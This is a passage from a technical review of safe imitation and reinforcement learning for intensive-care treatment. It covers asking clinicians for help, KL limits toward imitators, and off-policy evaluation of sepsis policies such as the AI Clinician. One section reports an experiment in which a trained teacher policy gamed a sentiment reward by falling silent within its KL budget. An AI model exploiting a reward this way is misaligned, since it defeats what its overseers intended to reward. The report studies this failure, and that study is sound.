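None of the policies above gives anyone the very high dose, so their results cannot show whether it would save 95% of patients or 40%. A program that treated patients itself could find out only by giving the dose, which may kill the patient, but if it avoids the dose it may miss the best treatment. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this dilemma the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell in advance which is which.

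*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version with two possible worlds. In medical terms, treatment A keeps the patient well and treatment B is fatal in the first world, and the effects are swapped in the second. A program that tries B first with probability $p$, and A otherwise, kills the patient with probability $p$ in the first world and $1-p$ in the second. Any program therefore has at least a 50% risk of killing the patient in at least one of the worlds.

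Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that a learner can make up for any error later, or that the environment restarts. Kosoy points out that algorithms that rely on restarts eventually enter every trap they meet. Some studies also judge a learner only on what it does from its present state onwards, so nothing a program did after killing its patient would count as a mistake. Plaut and colleagues object that a learner in Hell counts as optimal under this standard, because every action there is equally bad.

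Instead of experimenting, the program can use outside knowledge, which a developer can write down in advance or let the program ask for. In a *query*, the program asks the expert to choose the action in the current state. The answer shows what a clinician would do, but not what would happen if she did something else. If no clinician would ever give the very high dose, queries can keep the program from giving it, but they cannot show whether it works.

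### DAgger and recoverable mistakes

The best-known method that uses queries is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", from Ross and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. Fit a clone to the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the clone act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, fit a new clone to everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.
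5. After a set number of rounds, keep the version that does best in validation.

The clone therefore gets examples from the situations that its own mistakes lead to. Suppose it disagrees with the expert in a share $\varepsilon$ of the states that it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues prove that its regret is then at most

$$uH\varepsilon$$

where $H$ is the number of decisions and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With 18 decisions and a 1% error rate, the limit is 0.18 decisions if the expert can repair any mistake at the cost of one decision. If a mistake ruins the whole course, $u$ is 18 and the limit is 3.24, the same as the classical limit for cloning.

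Foster and colleagues call the worst-case cost of a single mistake the *recoverability parameter*:

$$\mu=\max_{s,a}\big(Q^{E}(s,\pi_E(s))-Q^{E}(s,a)\big)$$

Here $\pi_E(s)$ is the expert's choice, and $Q^{E}(s,a)$ is the expected reward if the program takes action $a$ and the expert makes every later decision. If the only reward is survival, $\mu$ is the largest drop in the chance of survival that one wrong treatment can cause. If one treatment can move a recovering patient into a medical dead-end, $\mu$ is close to 1.

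Whether it is worth questioning the clinician depends partly on $\mu$, the most that a single mistake can reduce the chance of survival. For a consistent expert who follows one rule throughout, DAgger's regret bound is proportional to $\mu H/n$, while the bound for cloning with logarithmic loss is proportional to $1/n$ when survival is the only reward. With 18 decisions, DAgger's bound is smaller only if no single mistake reduces the chance of survival by more than 1/18, or 5.6 percentage points. These are upper limits, so they do not settle which method does better in practice. But Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no method that queries the expert can improve on cloning in the worst case, even in benign environments. They expect querying to help in practice, for reasons the usual assumptions are too coarse to capture.

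DAgger's second step is hard to accept in a hospital, because it has a partly trained program treat patients so that a physician can mark its mistakes. Ross and colleagues let the expert keep control of a share of the decisions, which shrinks each round. In their experiments, however, the version that handed over control after the first round often did best. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes a way to choose which unfamiliar states to explore. The method uses a learned model of the environment to predict whether the program would return to expert-like behaviour, and favours states that are both uncertain and recoverable. For patients, that prediction would be least reliable in the states with the fewest records.

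### When querying helps beyond cloning

Two papers from 2026 find that the advantage of querying an expert depends on what the learner can represent. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate stronger ones on an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems. When the expert was a further-trained version of the student's own starting model, so that the student could represent it, imitating recorded answers was enough to match the expert. Having the expert assess the student's own answers made training neither better nor faster. When the student could not represent the expert, imitating recorded answers left it well short of the expert's performance.

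Their explanation applies even to a single decision. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that the student can represent, and let $C$ be the largest ratio between the probability that $\pi^*$ gives an action and the probability that the expert gives it. With $n$ recorded examples and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, every method that learns from the records alone has some task on which its loss is at least of the order of

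$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{C\log|\Pi|}{n}\right\}$$

Christiano describes a robot that can only stack blocks slowly. If the human stacked slowly in one trial out of 1,000, $C$ would be about 1,000, and the robot would need thousands of demonstrations to see slow stacking a few times. If it could ask about its own slow attempts, it would learn much sooner that they are good.

Asking an expert works only if the expert's feedback favours good results. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, each action is a point on a plane, and any point above the horizontal axis earns a reward of 1. The expert aims at a spot 2 units to the left and 2 units up. A student that cannot move its aim sideways still copies the height and earns 0.977 on average. A student that can only aim along the diagonal, where height equals sideways position, has to compromise between matching the expert's height and matching its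 sideways position, and earns 0.5. In their setting, the feedback is the probability that the expert would have given the student's answer. A physician who never gives vasopressors early would therefore rate early treatment at zero, even if it were the safest policy for a program that is slow to detect deterioration.

A program may also fail to represent clinicians' choices because they depend on things that do not affect the patient. Suppose two antibiotics work equally well and physicians pick between them by habit. To predict the choice, a program has to know everyone's habits, but it can estimate how well the drugs work without knowing them. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) presents OVI, an algorithm that observes no rewards and needs only a set of candidate value functions containing the expert's own, $Q^E$. For each decision in turn, OVI follows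 the policy it has learned so far up to that point and asks the expert what to do. It then picks the candidate value function under which the expert's answers most outperform its own choices, shifts its policy towards the actions with high values under that function, and repeats.

Viano and colleagues prove that queries are necessary here. On some tasks with two decisions and only two candidate value functions, any method without queries needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. They also tested learners of different sizes on four simulated control tasks. The expert network had 64 neurons per layer. Cloning and DAgger did well when the learner was as large as the expert but got worse with smaller learners, while OVI still did well with two neurons per layer.

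With 18 decisions and an accepted loss of 10 percentage points of survival, the guarantee requires about 19 billion queries, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. A variant needs about 580,000, but the program would still have to run through billions of courses of treatment. OVI also lacks the clone's advantage of limiting every kind of harm. In one synthetic test, its reward approached the expert's while its behaviour stayed as different from the expert's as before.

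Querying may also help because the expert may know more than the learner. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), a study of planning problems, DAgger lowered costs with every type of expert and made the most difference with one that had full information. A physician at the bedside also sees more than the chart contains. Her answer helps that patient, but if it depends on a sign that nobody records, the program cannot learn when to apply it to the next one.

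### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

With DAgger, the program acts first and the expert corrects it afterwards. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, reverse the order, so that the program hands over a decision when it is unsure what the expert would do. It can start with no data, needs no restarts and never stops learning. At each decision it does the following:

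1. Give every candidate model of the clinician a weight, based on how well it predicted the choices she made herself.
2. Rank the models by weight and keep the leading ones. The model in place $k$ stays if $w_k\ge\alpha\sum_{m\le k}w_m$, where $\alpha$ is a small number that the developer chooses.
3. For each treatment, find the lowest probability that any of the leading models gives it.
4. Choose a treatment with these probabilities. They add up to less than 1 if the models disagree, and the program uses the remaining probability, $\theta$, to ask the clinician to choose.

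Suppose two models are plausible:

| | Medium dose | High dose | Ask the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Program | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If Model A is right, the clinician picks the high dose in 30% of the cases that the program hands over, so patients receive it with a total probability of 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is 1.2 times the clinician's own rate. More generally, as long as the true model is among the leading ones, the program never chooses a treatment by itself more often than the clinician would, so the total probability of any treatment is at most $1+\theta$ times hers.

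Over a course of treatment, these factors multiply. If $\theta$ is 0.2 at each of 18 decisions, a harm could become up to 27 times as frequent. If the models agree closely enough that $\theta$ is 0.01, the factor is only 1.2, so a disaster that affects one in 10,000 of the clinician's patients could affect at most 1.2 in 10,000 of the program's. The clone in the earlier calculation, with 20,000 recorded courses, could cause the same disaster 17 times in 10,000 without violating its guarantee.

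A smaller $\alpha$ makes the program more cautious, but also makes it ask the clinician more often. Suppose Models A and B have weights of 0.60 and 0.37, and a third model, with a weight of 0.03, predicts that the clinician always gives the medium dose. At $\alpha=0.1$ the program ignores the third model. At $\alpha=0.01$ the program includes it, so it never gives the high dose on its own and asks the clinician half the time.

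Cohen and colleagues prove that the queries become rare. Let $|\mathcal A|$ be the number of treatments and $w$ the weight of the true model at the start. Then

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right]\le\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

An infinite sum can be finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the program asks the clinician less and less often, although it may never stop. A second theorem shows that the true model always stays among the leading ones with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. As long as it does, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the clinician acting remains unlikely with the program acting, and the program cannot take an action that she never takes.

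These limits are useless as numbers. With four doses, 1,000 equally weighted candidates and 95% confidence, $\alpha$ has to be 0.00005, and the sum may then reach about $7.7\times10^{17}$, so the program could ask at every one of its first 770 quadrillion decisions without violating the theorem. The theorem on unlikely events is just as loose, since for the first 18 decisions it limits only events whose probability has more than two million zeros after the decimal point.

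In a small simulation, the program did far better than the theorems guarantee. An employee of a travel agency chooses restaurants for three fussy clients by setting four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The program had about half a million candidate models of her taste. Clients would quit if they had strong evidence that somebody was choosing wrongly for them, and a single violation of an absolute demand was enough. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the program asked her about 487 times per run, and no client quit. A client needed a restaurant in three eighths of the steps, so the program asked in about 4% of those steps. However, the simulation was set up so that the true model was among the candidates.

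Cohen and colleagues call that the main weakness, since no computer model will match a real demonstrator exactly. The developer also has to choose $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$, and Cohen and colleagues have no general advice on estimating it. When $\alpha$ is set properly, the limit on queries grows with the fourth power of $1/w$. They suggest starting with a long run of the demonstrator's own decisions, which would raise the weight of the true model before the program begins to act. A hospital's records could serve this purpose, if the recorded clinicians treated patients as today's clinicians do.

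### Staying close to a learned imitator in new situations

A hospital could try to improve on its clinicians by searching for better treatments while limiting the KL divergence from a model trained to imitate them. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this limit gives patients little protection in unprecedented situations.

Part of the problem is that the divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Training on records keeps the divergence from the clinicians to the clone small, but if the clone gives the very high dose 1% of the time and clinicians never do, that divergence rises by only 0.01. If a new policy copies this clone exactly, the divergence from the new policy to the clone is zero, but the divergence from the new policy to the clinicians is infinite.

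New situations make this much worse. Consider an ideal imitator that weighs every possible computer model of the clinicians and favours those with short descriptions:

1. Each model has a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, such as the arrival of a new virus, and from then on does whatever maximises the reward.
2. The records cannot count against the twin, because the event is not in them.
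3. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the twin's description is only slightly longer. Every extra bit halves its weight, so a twin that is 10 bits longer keeps about a thousandth of the original's weight.
4. After the event, a policy that maximises the reward therefore pays a one-off penalty of about 7 *nats*, the unit of KL divergence when one uses natural logarithms. It can then go on maximising at no further cost.

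The clinicians' own caution does not affect this calculation. More records help only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

They looked for the same effect in Mixtral, a language model. They trained a program to play a teacher talking with a student, whose lines Mixtral wrote, and rewarded the program when the student's replies sounded positive. They capped the teacher's total KL divergence from Mixtral over a conversation at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once both had fallen silent, continued silence was easy to predict, so it added almost nothing to the KL divergence. In the 20-nat runs, the teacher also dropped the blank lines between turns, which left room for more rewards.

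Comparing transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat version in 85% of cases and over the 20-nat version in 89%. A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to pick out a behaviour that Mixtral shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are persistently silent even that often, so the trained teacher was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral's imitation of them. The experiment supports the claim that a program can steer an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour within a small budget, but it does not test whether the best way to maximise a reward is usually simple. The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that nobody can build.

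They instead measure a policy's divergence from the cautious imitator of 2022. As long as the true model is among the leading ones, that imitator never gives a treatment more probability than the clinicians do. The policy's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the clinicians, so limiting the first also limits the second. In a new situation, the leading models make different predictions, so the imitator gives most treatments a probability near zero and the program has to ask a clinician.

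Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute this imitator for a large model. A group of separately trained networks could stand in for the leading models. But where mistakes could be catastrophic, Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this unless there are strong reasons to think the group covers every important possibility. They also concede that any such limit holds back a program that could have done much better than people.

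### Safety without a cap on performance

Kosoy shows that a program with an advisor can avoid traps and still come close to the best achievable reward, even if the advisor does not. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The numbers of states, actions and hypotheses are finite. Each hypothesis describes both how actions change the state and how the advisor chooses, and one of them is true. The program sees the state and knows its reward.
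- In every state, the advisor takes only actions that do not lower the best value achievable in the long run.
- In every state, the advisor takes some action that is optimal in the long run with a probability above $\epsilon$.

An advisor who meets the last two conditions is called "$\epsilon$-sane", and the advisor must be $\epsilon$-sane under every hypothesis, not only the true one. The program picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed interval. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it lets the advisor choose. It updates its beliefs from what it observes and discards hypotheses that become too improbable.

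The program can outperform the advisor because it uses the advisor's choices as evidence of safety and selects the best safe action itself. Suppose the high dose in the dosing example really saves 90% of patients, and clinicians give it to 2% of them. That is enough for the program to infer that the dose is safe and give it to everyone, which would raise survival from 83.6% to 90%. A quantilizer could give the dose more often, but only up to its limit, and an imitator would keep giving it to 2% of patients.

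If the program plans 10,000 times as far ahead, Kosoy's limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth, while the limit on the number of handovers grows only tenfold. But with 1,000 hypotheses, the program would have to plan about $10^{18}$ decisions ahead before the loss limit ruled out any possible loss, even ignoring the other factors in the formula.

The condition on safe actions also excludes any treatment that gives a patient a lower chance of survival than the best one available. Death is permanent, so such a treatment lowers the best value achievable in the long run. If the high dose saves 90% of patients, the medium dose 85% and the low dose 80%, then the medium and low doses both count as steps into a trap, and clinicians who give them are not sane advisors. A developer could instead treat the hospital's whole stream of patients as one endless course of treatment. All three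 doses would then count as safe, because another patient arrives after a death and the best long-run value doesn't fall. But the guarantee would then allow the program to harm individual patients while it learns, which the safety condition was supposed to prevent.

### Matching a mentor when no two patients are alike

A finite list of states fits intensive care badly, since no two patients have exactly the same measurements. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states and replace Kosoy's hypotheses with an assumption that they call *local generalization*. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi^m$ the policy of the *mentor*, as they call the expert. For any two states, they assume that

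$$\big|\rho(s,\pi^m(s))-\rho(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

If the program treats a patient the same way the mentor treated a similar one, the added risk is at most proportional to the difference between the two patients. The paper's example is a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot, which probably carry similar risks of cancer.

The program predicts the mentor's choice and looks for the most similar earlier case in which the mentor, when asked, made that choice. If the case is close enough, the program makes that choice. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. Plaut and colleagues prove that the program's average reward approaches or exceeds the mentor's, while the share of decisions on which it asks falls towards zero. Because the program never observes rewards, it cannot learn where the mentor is wrong.

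Similarity alone would not be enough. In an earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general a program must either constantly ask for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The guarantee does hold if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for a program to learn if mistakes were harmless.

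| | Cohen and colleagues, 2022 | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the expert must be like | One of the candidate models fits exactly | Takes only trap-free actions and sometimes the best one | Follows a fixed rule from a known, learnable class |
| States | Any, including the full history | Finitely many | Infinitely many, with a measure of similarity |
| What the program's results approach | The expert's | The best possible | At least the expert's |

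The number of queries depends heavily on how many measurements describe a patient. With $d$ measurements and $T$ decisions, the limit on queries is proportional to

$$T^{(2d+1)/(2d+2)}$$

For a million decisions and two measurements, the formula gives 100,000 queries, or one for every ten decisions. With the 38 measurements in Sun and Tang's sepsis data, it gives about 838,000. The true number could be larger because the formula leaves out some factors. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect an initial set of records to reduce the queries considerably, and hospitals have such records.

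### Real clinicians as advisors

Kosoy's theorem makes the strongest assumptions about clinicians. Some of the 7.9% of sepsis decisions in which clinicians broke treatment guidelines were probably poor ones. An imitator repeats a clinician's rare fatal error about as rarely as she makes it, but Kosoy's program treats the error as proof that the action is safe. If the program's beliefs about outcomes are also wrong, it may take that action every time. The assumption that clinicians sometimes choose the best treatment can also fail, either because they share a misconception or because nobody has ever tried that treatment, as with the very high dose.

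Clinicians also differ from one another. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor has a single answer for each state, so two physicians on different shifts who would give different doses violate the assumption. The 2022 imitator handles this better because it allows the demonstrator to choose at random and to take the whole history into account, so a rota of physicians can count as one demonstrator if some candidate model describes it. The theorem on unlikely events also requires that the consequences of a treatment do not depend on who chose it. That condition could fail if a nurse who would question a strange order from a junior doctor does not question the same order from a computer.

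Local generalization depends on what the state contains. Two patients can have the same values for all 38 measurements while only one is allergic to penicillin, and copying the mentor's answer from one to the other could be fatal. Such patients therefore have to be far apart in the state space. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their program needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which does not exist.

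These works count queries but do not measure the burden on the person who answers them. A ward with 20 patients and one decision per patient per hour has 480 decisions a day. If each answer takes a clinician five minutes, asking about every decision would take 40 hours of clinician time a day.

| Share of decisions with a query | Queries per day | Clinicians' time per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (all steps of the travel-agency simulation) | 7 | 36 minutes |
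| 20% (the example with two models) | 96 | 8 hours |
| 84% (the formula for 38 measurements and a million decisions) | 402 | 34 hours |

A ward could manage the workload in the first row. The second row would take up a clinician's full shift, and in the third, answering the program's questions would take clinicians longer than treating the patients themselves.

The theorems assume an immediate answer, but a clinician may be busy with another patient. If she takes half an hour to answer, the patient spends that time on the current treatment, which may be the wrong one. Queries also come mostly from unusual patients, and several may arrive at once. Cohen and colleagues describe a method by Hoque and colleagues that starts asking when the estimated error passes one threshold and continues until it falls below a lower one. This method asks more questions but interrupts the expert less often.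 A clinician could then take over a patient for a while instead of answering isolated questions about someone she has not been following.

In a truly new situation, the clinician may not know what to do either. The guarantees for imitators are relative to her answers, so a program can meet them by following her guesses. When a new disease reaches the ward, the program can pass the "Heaven or Hell" problem on to her by asking, but she has no better way to solve it than the program does until somebody has tried the treatments.

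## Estimating a policy's results from old records

Before clinicians follow a new policy, a hospital needs some idea of how patients would fare under it. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from the records of patients whom clinicians treated using their own judgment. Most published results for learned treatment policies are estimates of this kind, including the finding that Smart Imitator would nearly halve sepsis mortality.

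### Reweighting the patients who match

*Importance weighting* relies on patients whose clinicians happened to do what the new policy recommends. These patients also stand in for those who received something else:

1. For each decision in a recorded course, divide the new policy's probability of the recorded treatment by the clinicians' probability of it.
2. Multiply these ratios over the whole course to get the patient's weight.
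3. Multiply each patient's outcome by the weight, and average over all patients.

In symbols, with $R_i$ for the outcome of patient $i$ and $n$ for the number of patients,

$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_B(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iR_i$$

Suppose a policy gives everyone in the dosing example the medium dose. The 680 patients who received that dose each get a weight of 1/0.68, or 1.47, and the others get zero. Of those 680 patients, 578 survived, so the policy's estimated survival rate is 578 × 1.47 / 1,000, or 85%. The estimate for a policy that gives everyone the high dose depends on just 20 of the 1,000 patients, each with a weight of 50.

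Over a long course of treatment the ratios multiply, and a few patients can end up with enormous weights. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, explain that the method is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This makes the estimate much steadier but introduces a bias that disappears as the number of records grows.

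Both versions need the clinicians' probabilities, which a hospital usually has to estimate with a clone. If the clone gives the recorded treatment a probability of 0.6 at each of 18 decisions when the true probability is 0.7, the weight is 16 times too large. Weighted importance sampling cancels this error if it is the same for every patient. If the error affects only stable patients, they count 16 times too much relative to the others.

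### How quickly matching courses run out

If a policy recommends exactly one treatment at each decision, a course gets a weight above zero only if the clinicians chose the recommended treatment every time. Suppose they do so with a probability of 70% at each of 18 decisions. Only $0.7^{18}$, or about 0.16%, of courses would then match. Among a hospital's 20,000 recorded courses, that is about 33, each with a weight of 614. If 40 happened to match and 34 of those patients survived, ordinary importance weighting would estimate the survival rate at 104%. The weighted version would estimate 85%, but from only 40 patients.

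The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all matching patients have the same weight, the effective sample size is the number of matching patients. Gottesman and colleagues found that a cohort of 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen for one sepsis policy.

The next table applies this to a hospital with 20,000 courses and a survival rate of 83.6%, assuming that survival rises by half a percentage point each time the policy's choice replaces a different one made by a clinician.

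| Agreement at each decision | Courses that match throughout | True gain in survival (points) | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 16,690 | 0.09 | ±0.2 |
| 95% | 7,944 | 0.45 | ±0.6 |
| 90% | 3,002 | 0.9 | ±1.2 |
| 80% | 360 | 1.8 | ±3.8 |
| 70% | 33 | 2.7 | ±12.7 |

A hospital can check a policy better when it stays close to the clinicians' decisions, but such a policy has less room to improve on their results. In this example, the margin of error is larger than the gain in every row, and the hospital comes nearest to detecting the gain at 90% to 95% agreement. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, not for discovering new treatments.

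Real decisions are not independent. A stable patient may need no drugs for three days, and a policy that recommends none will match the whole course. More courses therefore match than the table suggests, but many come from patients for whom there was little to decide.

### Filling the gaps with a model

*Fitted Q-evaluation* does not need any patient to match the policy throughout. It works backwards from the end of treatment:

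1. At the last decision, estimate survival for patients who received the policy's treatment in each state. Suppose it is 90% for stable patients and 60% for unstable ones.
2. Go back one decision and see where the policy's treatment led. If 80% of the patients who received it became stable and 20% unstable, its value is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84.
3. Continue to the first decision.

When states are continuous, a developer fits a function instead of taking averages. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a study of steroid treatment, repeats this update until the values settle:

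$$Q_{k+1}=\arg\min_f\ \mathbb E\Big[\big(r+\gamma\,Q_k(s',\pi(s'))-f(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Q-learning would use the best-looking treatment in the next state $s'$, whereas this update uses the one that the policy would choose, $\pi(s')$.

The method can join the first half of one patient's course to the second half of another's, so it extracts much more information from the same records. But this is valid only if the state contains everything that matters for what happens next. The fitted function also returns a value for treatments that nobody received. If the four doses in the dosing example are equally spaced, a straight line through the three recorded survival rates predicts that 95% of patients given the very high dose will survive.

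*Doubly robust* estimators start from a model's prediction and use importance weights to correct it. For a single decision,

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat V(s_i)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_B(a_i\mid s_i)}\big(r_i-\hat R(s_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

where $\hat R(s,a)$ is the predicted outcome of a treatment and $\hat V(s)$ the predicted outcome under the new policy. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that 90% of patients survive on the medium dose. It expects 612 survivors among the 680 who received it, but there were 578. The shortfall of 34, times the weight of 1.47, takes 5 percentage points off the prediction and gives the correct 85%. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average out to zero and the weights do no harm. The estimate is therefore correct if either part is. For longer courses, the developer applies the correction at every decision,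 starting with the last. For the very high dose there are no patients to supply a correction, so the estimate is just the model's guess.

No combination of these methods makes up for a missing confounder. In the version of the dosing example with unrecorded frailty, all of them estimate that 85% would survive if everyone received the medium dose, but the true figure is 82.1%. If the hospital had recorded frailty, the weights for patients on the medium dose would have been 3.5 for the frail and 1.17 for the sturdy, and the estimate would have been right. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove the general rule for a single decision, which is that a dataset may record different patients as identical only if they all have the same weight for each treatment. Otherwise the data may not determine the policy's value, however many records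 there are.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known estimate of this kind is for the AI Clinician, a treatment policy that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it on 17,083 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a second American database. They described each four-hour window by 48 variables and sorted the windows into 750 states. For each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, they counted how often patients moved from one state to another, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then computed the policy with the highest expected reward in this model, with a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death. They repeated this 500 times with different training patients and kept the policy whose estimated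 value, calculated by weighted importance sampling, had the highest lower confidence limit.

In the second database, the policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. It recommended less fluid than they gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while they gave them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

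An estimate of 84.5 is hard to believe. The model discounts rewards by 1% per window, so survival after 14 windows, about the average length of a course in MIMIC-III, is worth about 87 points. On that scale, the clinicians' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital. The policy's 84.5 corresponds to a mortality between 1% and 2%. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to lower sepsis mortality with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

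Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noted another odd result in the original paper, where a policy of never giving either drug also scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models. They attributed this to the estimator nearly ignoring patients whose treatment differed from the policy's. If a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the clinicians but not against a policy that would have done something else. They also trained a similar program on 5,366 patients who had received both drugs. It recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period.

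Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that their system was a proof of concept and far from ready to recommend doses directly to patients. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had built a different model from a narrower group of patients, and that one patient's course proves little. They agreed that the no-drug score was misleading because it was based on the healthiest patients. But they argued that the AI Clinician's score did not have this flaw, because its policy recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give.

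The objections to the reproduction are fair, but the defence of the estimate is weaker, because a policy's average dose does not show which patients get the most weight in its evaluation. Severity at admission provides a direct test of the weights, since no policy can change it. If the weights are right, the weighted average of severity should match the plain average, apart from chance. If it is lower, the estimate describes healthier patients than the full group.

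Two of the developers' own figures are also reasons for caution. In 237 of the 750 states, clinicians chose the recommended treatment no more than 5% of the time. To keep courses of treatment with mismatches in the evaluation, the developers assumed that the policy gives its recommended treatment 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining treatments. Even so, one mismatch makes a course's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, if clinicians choose the two treatments equally often. The developers also kept the policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' choices from 500 different groupings of patients into states. The lower confidence limit for the policy's results was above the upper limit for the clinicians' results in only 66.4% of these comparisons.

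Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the guidelines with Gottesman and others, which appeared a month before the criticism. The guidelines tell readers of such studies to ask whether the program had every variable that influenced the clinicians' decisions, how large the effective sample was, and whether the policy would behave as intended on new patients.

Later researchers tried to avoid the weights. Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) shortened the windows to one hour and built a simulator from the transitions in the records in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*. They report a recovery rate more than 3% higher than the clinicians'. A gain of that size is easier to believe, but "superhuman" here means better than clinicians in that simulator, which retains any hidden confounding from the clinicians' records.

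### Why patients who match a policy do better

The AI Clinician's developers cited the low mortality of patients whose treatment matched its recommendations as further support. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, a study of patients waking from anaesthesia, reports that outcomes were worse the further clinicians' settings were from the program's. Such patterns can appear even if the recommendations have no effect.

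Suppose 800 patients are stable and 200 are unstable, and the dose does not affect survival. Stable patients mostly receive a standard dose, which the program also recommends. Clinicians repeatedly adjust the doses of unstable patients, so those doses match the program's recommendations less often.

| | Patients who match | Deaths | Patients who do not match | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (5% die) | 640 | 32 | 160 | 8 |
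| Unstable (40% die) | 60 | 24 | 140 | 56 |
| All | 700 | 56 (8%) | 300 | 64 (21%) |

Patients whose treatment did not match the program's recommendation died more than two and a half times as often, although following the program would have saved nobody. An analyst who knows which patients were unstable can compare stable patients with each other and unstable patients with each other, and the difference disappears. If the records only partly capture instability, part of the difference remains.

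The same mechanism can produce the dose-dependent pattern. The sickest patients receive the highest doses, and some have their doses cut abruptly when a treatment fails or causes harm. Mortality then rises as the dose given moves further above or below any mid-range recommendation. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, which evaluates a policy for herbal prescriptions, acknowledges that patients whose care matched the policy may simply have been better managed.

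### VentPilot

The problem arises in a study of VentPilot that researchers in South Korea and the United States published in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. VentPilot recommends ventilator settings, and its developers trained it by offline reinforcement learning that also took account of intensive care physicians' preferences. The study included 4,296 adults, according to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026): 3,002 for developing the system, 283 in Seoul for internal validation and 1,011 at Mayo Clinic for external validation.

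Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in the Seoul group and 3.1 more in the larger Mayo Clinic group. The researchers weighted both comparisons to adjust for differences between patients, but they did not assign anyone to treatment guided by VentPilot.

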